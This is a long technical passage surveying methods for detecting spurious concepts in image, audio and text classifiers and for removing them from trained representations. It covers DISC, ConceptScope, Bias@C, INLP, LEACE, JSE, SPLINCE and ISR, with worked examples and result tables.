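If cats in environment j are mostly on beds, a training step there pulls the "cat" weights towards the "bed" direction. Training moves weights against the gradient, so the sign has to be reversed for a positive score to mean a stronger link, as in the proof that Wu and colleagues give. DISC assigns each concept to the class where its scores have the highest total. The concept sensitivity is then the variance of those scores across environments:

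Sᵢ = Var(tᵢ(1), …, tᵢ(k))

The invented scores below for the class "cat" show what this detects. The last column is the variance divided by the square of the mean.

| Concept | Scores in four environments | Mean | Variance | Variance / mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Ears | 0.5, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Carpet | 0.08, 0.01, 0.05, 0.0 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.84 |
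| Sofa | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

"Bed" has about 80 times the variance of "ears", although "ears" has the higher mean, so an analyst who ranked concepts by average strength would wrongly suspect "ears". "Carpet" varies as much as "bed" relative to the size of its scores, but those scores are ten times smaller, so its variance is no larger than that of "ears". Concept sensitivity therefore depends on both how unstable a concept is and how strongly it affects the classifier. That is reasonable for deciding what to fix first, but it can miss a spurious concept whose effect is weak.

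Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, use the normalised version. They examine a trained model whose inputs are separate features, such as the columns of a hospital record. For each domain other than a chosen reference domain, they replace a feature's values with values drawn from the reference domain and record the average change in the model's output. They then divide the variance of these average changes by the square of their mean. In a linear model, this cancels the feature's weight, so the test can detect even a feature with a small weight. However, dividing by a mean close to zero also magnifies noise.

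The method needs at least three domains, and the other domains must lie at unequal distances from the reference. Suppose a scanner reads one unit too high at one hospital, one unit too low at another, and correctly at the reference hospital. Both errors have the same size, so the measure is zero and the scanner reading looks stable. If one of the other hospitals is the reference instead, the distances are one and two units, and the measure is no longer zero. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying every domain as the reference and keeping the highest value.

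### The cure step

DISC uses the sensitivities to change the training data. Wu and colleagues add beds to the other classes, so that a bed no longer distinguishes cats from dogs. Deleting every bed from the cat photographs would be difficult, and they argue that removing spurious attributes can add noise and lead to overfitting.

For each class, DISC draws concepts with a probability proportional to their sensitivity. If "bed" and "wrinkled" belong to "cat" with sensitivities of 0.10 and 0.05, it draws "bed" twice as often. It then blends an image of the drawn concept into a training image from another class:

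X′ = λX + (1 − λ)X_concept

The label stays the same, so a dog blended with a bed is still labeled a dog. The weight λ is random, with an average of one half. The network trains on these blends. DISC recomputes the sensitivities at every epoch (one pass through the training data) because a network that stops using one spurious concept may start relying on another.

### What DISC gained, and from which part

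Wu and colleagues tested DISC on four image datasets. In MetaShift, the training images show cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. Waterbirds is the dataset described earlier. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use from five regions of the world. ISIC contains photographs of benign skin lesions and melanomas, with seven spurious attributes such as rulers, ink and hair.

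The ISIC figures are AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion. Guessing gives 50%, and results can fall below that because the test sets reverse the correlations in the training sets. The other columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last three rows are versions of DISC with one part changed.

| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
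| ERM | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| ERM with ordinary data augmentation | 65.7% | 76.4% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| IRM | 64.7% | 75.6% | 30.0% | 45.5% |
| Group DRO | 66.0% | 90.6% | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| DISC | 73.5% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |
| DISC, random concept images | 64.5% | 85.9% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| DISC, sensitivities fixed at the start | 68.3% | 86.5% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| DISC, reweighting instead of blending | 62.5% | 81.4% | 32.0% | 35.9% |

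DISC was clearly best on MetaShift and ISIC, though its 55.1% on ISIC is only a little better than guessing. It did worse than Group DRO on Waterbirds, even though it used group labels there, since Wu and colleagues also gave the rare groups extra weight. On FMoW, its lead over ERM with ordinary augmentation (random changes to the training images) is smaller than the variation between DISC's runs, and ERM with augmentation had the higher average accuracy, 55.5% against 53.9%.

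The version with random concept images shows how much the discovery step contributes. On ISIC, blending in arbitrary colours and textures gave about two thirds of DISC's gain over ERM and beat every other method in the table except DISC. On MetaShift and FMoW, random images helped little or not at all, so DISC's gain there depended on choosing the right concepts. Reweighting the training images that were unlikely to contain the sensitive concepts did about as well as ERM on three of the four datasets. Reweighting is limited because very few such images may exist.

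### Concepts missing from the bank, and concepts that never vary

A concept bank can't contain every concept, so Wu and colleagues tested DISC after deleting concepts the classifier wrongly relied on. On MetaShift, they deleted "sofa" and "bed", and the three most sensitive concepts for "cat" changed from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley". Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On Waterbirds, they deleted "bamboo" and "forest", and the top concepts for "landbird" changed from "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot" to "canopy", "ground" and "plant". Accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

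DISC tolerates such gaps in the concept bank because related concepts have similar CAVs. Forests and canopies share leaves and greenness, so blending in canopies has much the same effect as blending in forests. The concept names are less reliable than the accuracy, however. The bank contains no ruler, and on ISIC one of the top concepts was "stripes", which resemble a ruler's markings. A reader who saw only that name might look for a pattern on the skin. Analysts should look at the training images that score highest on a sensitive concept before deciding what it is.

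A larger bank does not help DISC detect a spurious concept that always accompanies the label. In the invented "sofa" row above, a sofa appears in every cat photograph and in no dog photograph. The score stays at 0.6 however DISC divides the photographs, so the variance is zero and "sofa" looks even more trustworthy than "ears". The proof that DISC beats ERM therefore assumes that the presence of each spurious concept varies between environments by more than some fixed amount.

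DISC also computes each variance from only two or three scores, because Wu and colleagues used two clusters per class on MetaShift and three on the other datasets. More clusters generally did not help, perhaps because they start to reflect insignificant differences between images.

### Candidates from the images themselves

An analyst can extract candidate concepts from the data instead of writing a list of them. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a representation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Individual entries tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell. Choi and Lim trained their autoencoder on representations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A language model then wrote a short description of each entry, for human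 readers only.

ConceptScope sorts the concepts of each class into three types. Target concepts are what makes the class recognisable, context concepts are everything else, and bias concepts are the context concepts that are unusually prominent in that class. To separate targets from context, Choi and Lim hide the part of the image where a concept is active and measure how well CLIP still matches the image to the class name. They also do the reverse and hide everything except the concept. For a class y they compute

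necessity = average of P(y | whole image) / P(y | image without the concept)

sufficiency = average of P(y | concept alone) / P(y | whole image)

where P is CLIP's matching score, and they take the mean of the two. Suppose the score for "sea turtle" is 0.30 for the whole photograph, 0.20 with the shell hidden and 0.27 for the shell alone. The shell's necessity is 1.5 and its sufficiency 0.9, for a mean of 1.2. If hiding the sand leaves the score at 0.30 and sand alone scores 0.15, the mean for sand is 0.75. A concept counts as a target if its mean is well above the average for the class. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above that of the other context concepts.

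In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater. ConceptScope also found associations that nobody had annotated, such as necklaces with mannequins and New York City with ice rinks. To test it on known biases, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten test images where a bias concept was most active and checked how many contained the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all of them did. On NICO++, a harder dataset, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

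These results describe the dataset, and a classifier may not use every bias in its training data. ConceptScope sorts concepts by matching scores from CLIP, without using the classifier under suspicion. Its threshold for a bias concept also compares concepts only within a single class, so a background that is equally common in every class could pass even though it does not help predict the label. An analyst with data from several domains could fix both problems by using ConceptScope only to list candidates, then measuring how the classifier's dependence on each one varies across domains.

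ConceptScope is also limited by what CLIP represents. Its concepts predicted emotions and textures less accurately than objects, and Choi and Lim recommend training a new autoencoder for very different images, such as medical scans. For skin lesions, *S²COPE* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate concepts. On ISIC data, it produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", though it was given no hint that coloured calibration patches accompany benign lesions. DISC's fixed concept bank had only general colours and textures for such images.

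Simple correlation can also be enough to find candidates. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) selected words with a correlation coefficient above 0.2 on MetaShift, and these included all four known spurious concepts: bed, sofa, bench and bike. Correlation also selects genuine concepts, so the later steps still matter. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also examines the classifier itself, tracing which internal concepts influence the score for a class. It then looks for strongly influential concepts that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased dataset, which is in effect a second domain.

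The approach extends to sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in training recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them. The method correctly described three of these and raised no false alarms, but it described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

### Concepts in text

Different words can express the same concept. "Salsa", "burger" and "Thai steak" all indicate food, and a classifier that has learned to link food with good reviews may apply the link to a dish it never saw in training. Yuhang Zhou, Paiheng Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, used ChatGPT to find such concepts. They asked it which concepts each text contained, counted the answers, and chose frequent concepts that should not affect the label, such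 as music in film reviews. They then had ChatGPT check every text twice for the chosen concepts and kept only the texts where both answers agreed. For "service" in restaurant reviews, ChatGPT's labels matched the human gold standard 90.4% of the time, compared with an average agreement of 92.9% among five human annotators.

To measure whether a classifier uses a concept C, they compare its accuracy on texts with and without C, separately for each label. With two labels,

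Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

where Δ₁ is the accuracy on positive texts that contain C minus the accuracy on positive texts that don't, and Δ₀ is the same difference for negative texts. Suppose a classifier is 89% accurate on film reviews that don't mention music. If its accuracy is 95% on positive reviews that mention music and 83% on negative ones, Δ₁ is 6, Δ₀ is −6 and Bias@C is 12. DistilBERT, a small language model, had almost exactly this value for "music" after training on ordinary reviews from the film site IMDB. For "price" in Yelp reviews its value was close to zero.

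A nonzero Bias@C does not prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Reviewers who mention a film's music may give clearer praise, which would make their positive reviews easier to classify. The researchers therefore also trained models on data from which they had removed all texts that contained the concept and had one particular label. When every training review that mentioned food was positive, Bias@C for food in one restaurant dataset rose from −0.7 to 14.9. In most other cases the bias also shifted in the same direction as the data, but for "music" it fell from 12.1 to 8.3.

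They also tested whether the bias comes from only a few words. Masking the ten words most associated with each concept lowered the average size of the bias only from 4.9 to 4.4. Balancing the labels by adding texts that ChatGPT had rewritten to include the concept lowered it to 2.7. Like DISC, this method adds the suspect concept to examples with the other label.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of conceptual shortcut in beer reviews. A classifier that rates a beer's palate may base its rating on whether the review discusses aroma at all, or on the reviewer's opinion of the aroma. Finding the second kind requires labels for the opinion as well as the topic.

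*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examines whether a classifier uses the correlations found in its data. A language model proposes patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence of a pair, and writes each as a short check that a computer can run on any text. The researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

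On natural language inference, BERT, a 2018 language model, used nine of the ten patterns that had passed the statistical tests, and the later RoBERTa used six. One pattern made a label's odds about ten times as high, but neither model depended on it. On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test had a significant effect. These were sentiment words, and a rewrite that preserves the sentiment should leave a good classifier's answer unchanged.

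The edits give more direct evidence than Bias@C that a classifier uses a pattern, but only for patterns that a short program can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot detect topics, styles or other semantic shortcuts, the kind Yuhang Zhou and colleagues studied. The edits may also change something else in the text. When several patterns occur together, the method removes them together, so it can overstate the effect of each.

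None of these three text methods compares domains. *CURE* (2025) mentions an earlier framework that did, by using stability across datasets to help identify spurious words. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this requires at least one dataset without the pattern, and datasets whose annotators followed similar instructions often contain the same patterns. The same problem arises when every cat photograph contains a sofa.

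### When a CAV tracks something else

Every score based on a CAV assumes that the vector represents the concept it is named after. The usual check is whether the linear classifier behind the CAV can recognise the concept in new images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that this check is unreliable by building false-positive CAVs without any exposure to the concept they are supposed to detect.

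For "horse", they first trained an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second classifier with these 50 images as its "horse" examples. Over 148 concepts, the second classifiers recognised the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects from similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

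Some of this resemblance follows from the design, because the first classifier had seen horses and selected the second one's examples. In a separate, more persuasive test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out the objects and placed them on random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The unnatural look of the composite images may explain part of the fall, but the classifiers clearly relied heavily on backgrounds. Only about 16% of the image evidence in favour of a concept came from the object itself. Many classifiers for "building" responded to the upper corners of the picture, probably because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

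Other ways of computing the CAV helped somewhat. Giving a feature the same weight wherever it appears in the image raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 55% to 57%. Training the classifier to also mark the object's outline raised it to 61%, but this lowered accuracy on normal images to 73% and requires outlines for the training images. Maps of where in an image the evidence came from were good at exposing subtle errors such as the sky in the corners. The more common check of looking at the highest-scoring images was less effective.

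If the CAV for "bed" mostly tracks bedrooms, a high sensitivity for "bed" may mean that the classifier relies on curtains, lamps or indoor light rather than beds. This error may not lower DISC's accuracy much, because DISC blends in whole images and a generated picture of a bed is likely to show the bedroom too. Misnaming the concept matters more to an analyst who wants to report the cause, collect new photographs without beds, or delete the "bed" direction from the representation.

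### Genuine concepts that look unstable

Even with perfect CAVs, a genuine concept can look unstable, like the bone spurs and the sign of edema in the previous section. DISC groups the photographs of each class by appearance, so one cluster of cats might be close-ups and another might show cats curled up asleep. Visible ears would then be common in one cluster and rare in the other, and "ears" could get a high sensitivity. The cure step would then blend ears into the dog photographs and train the network to ignore a useful feature.

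The choice of concept categories partly protects against this. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues used only the colour, texture and nature categories, so DISC could not flag "beak", which is in another category. On MetaShift they used the entire bank, which includes "ear", "paw" and even "cat".

Vlontzos and colleagues say that their measure will wrongly flag a genuine feature if its distribution shifts between domains. They tested it on a model that predicts bicycle rentals, using different groups of months as the domains, and it recovered six of the eight features they counted as causal. The average temperature differed between these domains by 6 to 9 °C. Warm weather plausibly does make people cycle, but the measure cannot distinguish a real shift in temperature from one caused by a badly calibrated sensor.

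They recommend first checking whether the averages of the presumed genuine features are stable across domains. This helps only if the analyst already has some idea which features are genuine. The analyst can check for an unstable concept more directly by comparing cases that match on it. For example, if ears are rarer in one domain, the analyst can compare the classifier's performance on cats with visible ears in each domain. Similar results would suggest that only the frequency of ears has changed.

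Language is a harder case. Eisenstein describes a toy grammar in which a reviewer can express a negative opinion as "is disappointing" or "isn't great", and a positive one as "is great" or "isn't disappointing". Suppose two websites each have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. On website A, half the negative reviews and a tenth of the positive ones contain "isn't", so a review with "isn't" is negative 83% of the time. On website B the proportions are reversed, so such a review is negative only 17% of the time. The link between "isn't" and the label reverses, although the word means the same thing on both sites, and a classifier that ignored it would misread every review that contains it. The classifier should instead use "isn't" together with the adjective after it, which any English speaker could work out but a list of unstable words would not show.

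Whether a concept is spurious also depends on the task, as it did for birds and their backgrounds. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification*, Amjad, Seitz and colleagues (2026) examined networks that name the objects in everyday photographs. People featured heavily in the explanations for "tennis racket", and 91% of the photographs with a backpack also contained a person. A person may be an acceptable clue to a backpack when sorting holiday pictures, but not when looking for unattended luggage at a station.

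## Removing the concept from a trained representation

Once an analyst has decided that a concept is spurious, the remedy that takes the least computation is to delete it from the trained network's representation. The earlier layers stay as they are, and only the final linear classifier needs retraining. This can work only if the network has also learned the genuine features but gives them too little weight.

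### Projection and linear guardedness

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier, or probe, that predicts the concept from the representation z.
2. Scale the probe's weight vector to length 1 and call it v. This is a CAV.
3. Replace every representation with z′ = z − (v·z)v.
4. Retrain the final layer on the new representations.

Step 3 projects out the direction v, so two representations that differ only along v become identical and the final layer gives them the same output.

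One pass rarely removes a concept such as "water background" completely, because the concept tends to occupy several directions and a new probe can detect it in those that remain. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) therefore repeats the first three steps until a new probe does no better than guessing. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE, 2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula.

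Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, explain the condition that LEACE satisfies. A representation is linearly guarded against a concept c if no linear classifier can predict c from it better than a constant guess, where "better" means with a lower average loss. This is equivalent to zero covariance between c and every entry of the representation. If P is the matrix of the projection and Σ_zc is the vector of covariances between the entries of z and c, the condition is

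P Σ_zc = 0

Many projections bring the covariance between the representation z and the concept c to zero, and LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least on average. For a concept with two values, LEACE in effect computes the best least-squares prediction of c from z, then subtracts just enough of that prediction from each entry of z to bring the entry's covariance with c to zero.

### How projection damages the task

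Suppose a representation of bird photographs has two coordinates. One equals the label y, which is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The other equals the concept c, which is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The two have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, so they agree in 90% of the photographs. The ideal edit would delete the second coordinate and leave the first unchanged.

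The covariance with c is 0.8 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, so linear guardedness requires deleting the direction (0.8, 1). A simple probe that subtracts the average land photograph from the average water photograph finds the same direction. Projecting it out leaves a single number:

(y − 0.8c) / 1.28

After the edit, the task signal has zero covariance with c, as intended. Its size was 1 in every group before the edit. It is now 1.41 in the minority groups, where y and c differ, but only 0.16 in the majority groups, where they agree. The edit has therefore removed most of the task signal from the majority groups, which contain 90% of the photographs.

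This loss causes errors when the data are noisy. If each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is 98% accurate in every group. After the projection, the best linear classifier is 62% accurate in the majority groups and almost perfect in the minority ones. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in simulations with 20 features, two of them correlated at 0.8. After LEACE, a retrained classifier was about 92% accurate where label and concept differed and about 56% accurate where they agreed.

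The remaining number also still depends on the concept, because it contains −0.8c. A water background therefore now counts as evidence for a landbird. Holstege and colleagues show an example from Waterbirds in which a classifier, after INLP, labelled a waterbird as a landbird because of the water behind it. Guardedness does not rule this out, because it holds only for data with the same correlation as the data used to compute the projection. In new photographs where bird and background are independent, a linear classifier could recover the background from the projected number 75% of the time.

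A representation containing only y would be ideal for the task but would fail the guardedness condition, because y has a covariance of 0.8 with c. Any projection that achieves guardedness on such data must therefore damage the task signal. The conflict disappears if the analyst computes the covariances on a sample in which all four groups are equally common, because y then has a covariance of 0 with c, while c has a covariance of 1 with itself. This requires enough examples of the rare groups, and Waterbirds has very few.

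### Why probes pick up task features

In the example without noise, an ordinary least-squares probe finds the direction (0, 1) without any balancing. But *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that analysts can't rely on a better probe to make balancing unnecessary, even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly and occupy separate coordinates from the task features.

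Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when trained for long enough on separable data. If the task features also separate the examples nearest the boundary, giving those features some weight moves these examples further from it. The max-margin probe therefore uses the task features, even though they don't improve its accuracy.

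A small change to the bird example shows this. Suppose the water coordinate is 1 in a typical waterbird photograph but 2 in photographs of landbirds on water, where more water is visible. The water photographs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and the land photographs mirror them at (−1, −1) and (1, −2). Probes with directions (0, 1) and (1, 2) both separate the water photographs from the land photographs perfectly. The nearest examples are 1 from the boundary of the first probe, while every example is 1.34 from the boundary of the second. The max-margin probe is therefore (1, 2), which gives the bird half as much weight as the water.

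Projecting out a slanted direction like this mixes the task and the concept in the remaining coordinates, and later projections can't undo the mixing. Each further INLP step also shrinks the representation, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough steps can reduce it to zero.

To see how much this matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to "clean" classifiers, which they had trained on examples that all shared one value of the concept. A clean classifier does not use the concept, so removing the concept should leave its accuracy unchanged. They tried three real text tasks:

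- detecting contradictions in MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, with negation words as the concept
- detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept
- classifying a tweet's sentiment, with the author's race as the concept

Whenever label and concept were correlated in the data used for INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on the two Twitter tasks. The final layer stayed frozen in these runs, so retraining it might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

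Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably help. On a synthetic task, the researchers added or removed the concept in the text and measured how much the prediction changed. When the label and concept agreed in 80% of the examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop after several INLP steps. By then, changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began.

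Adversarial removal has similar problems. It trains the representation to support the task while making the concept hard for a probe to predict. Kumar and colleagues prove that a representation containing the concept can be just as hard for the probe as one without it, while giving a larger margin on the task. Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI without eliminating it, had little effect on the Twitter tasks, and in one test made a clean classifier start using the concept.

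### Estimating the task and the concept together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), the remedy that Holstege, Wouters and colleagues propose, fits a probe for the concept and a probe for the task at the same time. Both are logistic regressions on the same representations. JSE minimises the sum of their losses under the constraint that their weight vectors are perpendicular:

w_c · w_y = 0

In the bird example, this gives (0, 1) for the concept and (1, 0) for the task. Tilting the concept probe towards y would force the task probe to subtract c, which would worsen its predictions because y and c usually agree.

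Real concepts occupy more than one direction, so JSE runs two nested loops. The inner loop finds a task direction, projects it out, and repeats until no task direction remains. The concept direction it then finds is perpendicular to every task direction JSE has identified. The outer loop removes this concept direction from the original representations and restarts the inner loop.

JSE uses two statistical tests to decide when to stop removing directions. A direction counts as part of the concept only if it predicts the concept better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the task. INLP already used a version of the first test. The second keeps JSE from deleting a direction that mostly describes birds just because birds and backgrounds are correlated. Both tests give the four groups equal weight, so JSE needs concept labels and some examples in every group.

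In the comparison below, the label and the concept agreed in 90% of training examples and half of test examples. In MultiNLI, the concept was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. RLACE is another projection method, which trains the projection against a probe. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, nothing removed | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
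| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On Waterbirds, the classifier did worse with LEACE than with the concept left in place. With LEACE, accuracy was 61% and 79% in the two majority groups but 91% and 95% in the minority groups, as expected from the worked example. With JSE, it was between 89% and 92% in all four groups. When label and concept were independent in training, every removal method and ERM reached about 87% or 88% on the worst group.

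LEACE did better than JSE on MultiNLI. JSE was weakest in the minority groups, so its classifier still used the exclamation marks, while LEACE overcorrected and was weakest in the majority groups. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training BERT on the biased data makes the representations of the two concepts overlap, which would violate JSE's assumption that they are perpendicular. In simulated data with an angle of 75° between the task and concept directions, JSE removed a little of the task and left a little of the concept, but it still beat the other methods. JSE was also less reliable when the sample was small and the correlation was strong.

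JSE passed a clean-classifier test of the kind Kumar and colleagues recommend. Of the removal methods applied to a BERT model trained without the exclamation marks, JSE was the only one that did not lower the model's accuracy.

### Keeping guardedness while preserving the label's covariance

JSE does not achieve linear guardedness. In the bird example, it keeps y, which still predicts the background correctly 90% of the time. That is acceptable if the goal is a classifier that ignores backgrounds, but it may not be if the goal is to hide a person's gender from programs that use the representation.

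SPLINCE, also called SPLICE, is the method that Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters designed for such cases. It keeps the guardedness condition and adds a second one, that the projection must not change the covariance between the representation and the label:

P Σ_zc = 0 and P Σ_zy = Σ_zy

Among the projections that satisfy both conditions, SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the representations least. A solution exists unless the representations' covariances with the label and with the concept lie along the same direction.

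The next table shows the length of the vector that remains after each method edits the noise-free, two-coordinate bird example.

| Edit | Where y = c | Where y ≠ c | Linearly guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular projection | 0.16 | 1.41 | Yes |
| LEACE | 0.20 | 1.80 | Yes |
| SPLINCE | 0.71 | 6.40 | Yes |
| JSE | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

SPLINCE restores the covariance with y by stretching what is left after removing the concept. But it stretches any noise by the same factor, and in all three guarded versions the signal is still nine times weaker in the majority groups than in the minority groups. A retrained final layer can also cancel the stretching by shrinking its weights.

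Holstege and colleagues prove in general that two projections that send the same directions to zero lead to identical predictions if the analyst retrains a linear or logistic classifier without regularisation, provided the training loss has a unique minimum. SPLINCE therefore has no advantage over LEACE for an analyst who retrains the last layer this way, and any improvement from changing the projection must come from choosing a better direction to delete.

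One situation where the choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters is retraining with regularisation. Regularisation penalises large weights, and the classifier needs only small weights to use a signal that SPLINCE has stretched. In tests on short biographies and on toxic comments in three languages, SPLINCE had higher worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the correlation between label and concept was strong.

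The other is to leave the last layer frozen, as is common with large language models. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about professions and measured how strongly two scores influenced the choice between "he" and "she". The stereotype score is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and the factual score is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". Each figure is the factor by which a one-unit increase in the score multiplied the odds of "he".

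| Model and edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.4 |

A factor of 1 would mean no influence, so both methods removed the stereotype and slightly overshot. SPLINCE kept more of the factual information than LEACE, but the models' use of it still changed. The factor for that information rose by half in one model and fell by almost a third in the other, although the covariance was the same before and after. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps, and report that the method sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

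### Finding the spurious subspace from domains

All the methods so far need to know which training examples contain the concept. Data from several domains can replace those labels. Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), which Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, introduce, assumes that the invariant features of a class have the same distribution in every domain, while the averages of its spurious features move. The version called ISR-Mean works as follows:

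1. In each domain, average the representations of one class, such as waterbirds.
2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to see how these averages differ between domains.
3. Treat the directions with the largest differences as the spurious subspace and project them out.
4. Fit a linear classifier with ERM on what remains, using the data from all domains.

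Suppose a network represents beak shape, water and grey sky in three coordinates. The average waterbird is at (1, 0.9, 0.8) on website A, (1, 0.6, 0.5) on website B and (1, 0.9, 0.3) on website C. The difference between A and B is (0, 0.3, 0.3), and the difference between A and C is (0, 0, 0.5). These two differences span the plane of water and sky, so ISR-Mean removes water and sky and keeps beak shape. With only A and B, it would remove just the direction (0, 1, 1), and the representation would still encode how much more water than grey sky an image has, as in the earlier example with the same websites.

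ISR-Mean needs at least d_s + 1 domains to find a spurious subspace of d_s dimensions, the same number that IRM needs in this model. Two variants need fewer:

- ISR-Cov compares how the representations of a class spread around their average. It subtracts the covariance matrix of one domain from that of another and keeps the directions in which the difference is zero. Two domains are enough if the variance of the spurious features differs between them.
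- ISR-Multiclass pools the movements of all k classes and needs d_s/k + 1 domains, with the fraction rounded up. With 10 spurious dimensions and 5 classes, 3 domains suffice instead of 11.

These counts assume unlimited data and features that combine linearly. In theory, the differences between domains drop to exactly zero outside the spurious subspace, which would reveal d_s, but with real samples they only become small, so the analyst has to choose d_s.

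Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the representations of networks they had already trained with ERM or Group DRO. In this version of MultiNLI, the spurious concept is the presence of negation words. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.9% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| ERM, then ISR-Mean | 76.1% | 55.4% | 72.6% |
| ERM, then ISR-Cov | 82.5% | 79.7% | 74.2% |
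| Group DRO | 90.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO, then ISR-Cov | 91.0% | 90.4% | 78.9% |

ISR-Cov closed much of the gap between ERM and Group DRO without retraining the network, though it lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95% to 90%. With two domains, the class averages can differ along only one direction, which may explain why ISR-Mean did worse than ISR-Cov.

However, these tests do not show that ISR works without concept labels, because Wang and colleagues used the spurious attribute itself as the domain. All the Waterbirds photographs with water formed one domain, and all those with land formed the other. Domains such as real hospitals or websites would differ less sharply. ISR does need few such labels, since ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% with domain labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images.

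ISR compares averages within a class, so differences in disease rates between hospitals don't bias it as they can bias IRM. But like the searches in the previous section, it can treat a genuine feature as spurious if that feature shifts between domains. It may then remove part of the beak direction along with the water direction.

### Deleting named parts of a representation

The directions that LEACE or ISR removes have no names, so an analyst can't easily see what else they contain. An alternative is to split the representation into parts that people can inspect and delete those irrelevant to the task.

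In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for CLIP. They collect the representations of many images in a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find its main directions. These directions usually mix several themes, so the researchers rotate them until each image has large values on a few directions and near-zero values on the rest. They name each direction using the text descriptions whose CLIP representations point most strongly along it. One direction matched photographs of butterflies feeding on flowers.

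They split the representations of each dataset into 50 such concepts, deleted the ones that matched descriptions of the background, and reassembled the rest. They then classified each image by comparing the result with the text for each class name, without training a classifier. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Splitting and reassembling the representation without deleting anything gave only 39.0%, so the deletion explains almost all of the gain. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.2% originally, 74.9% after reassembly and 75.1% after deletion, so removing the gender concepts had almost no effect. A background is probably easier to separate from a bird than gender is from the rest of a face.

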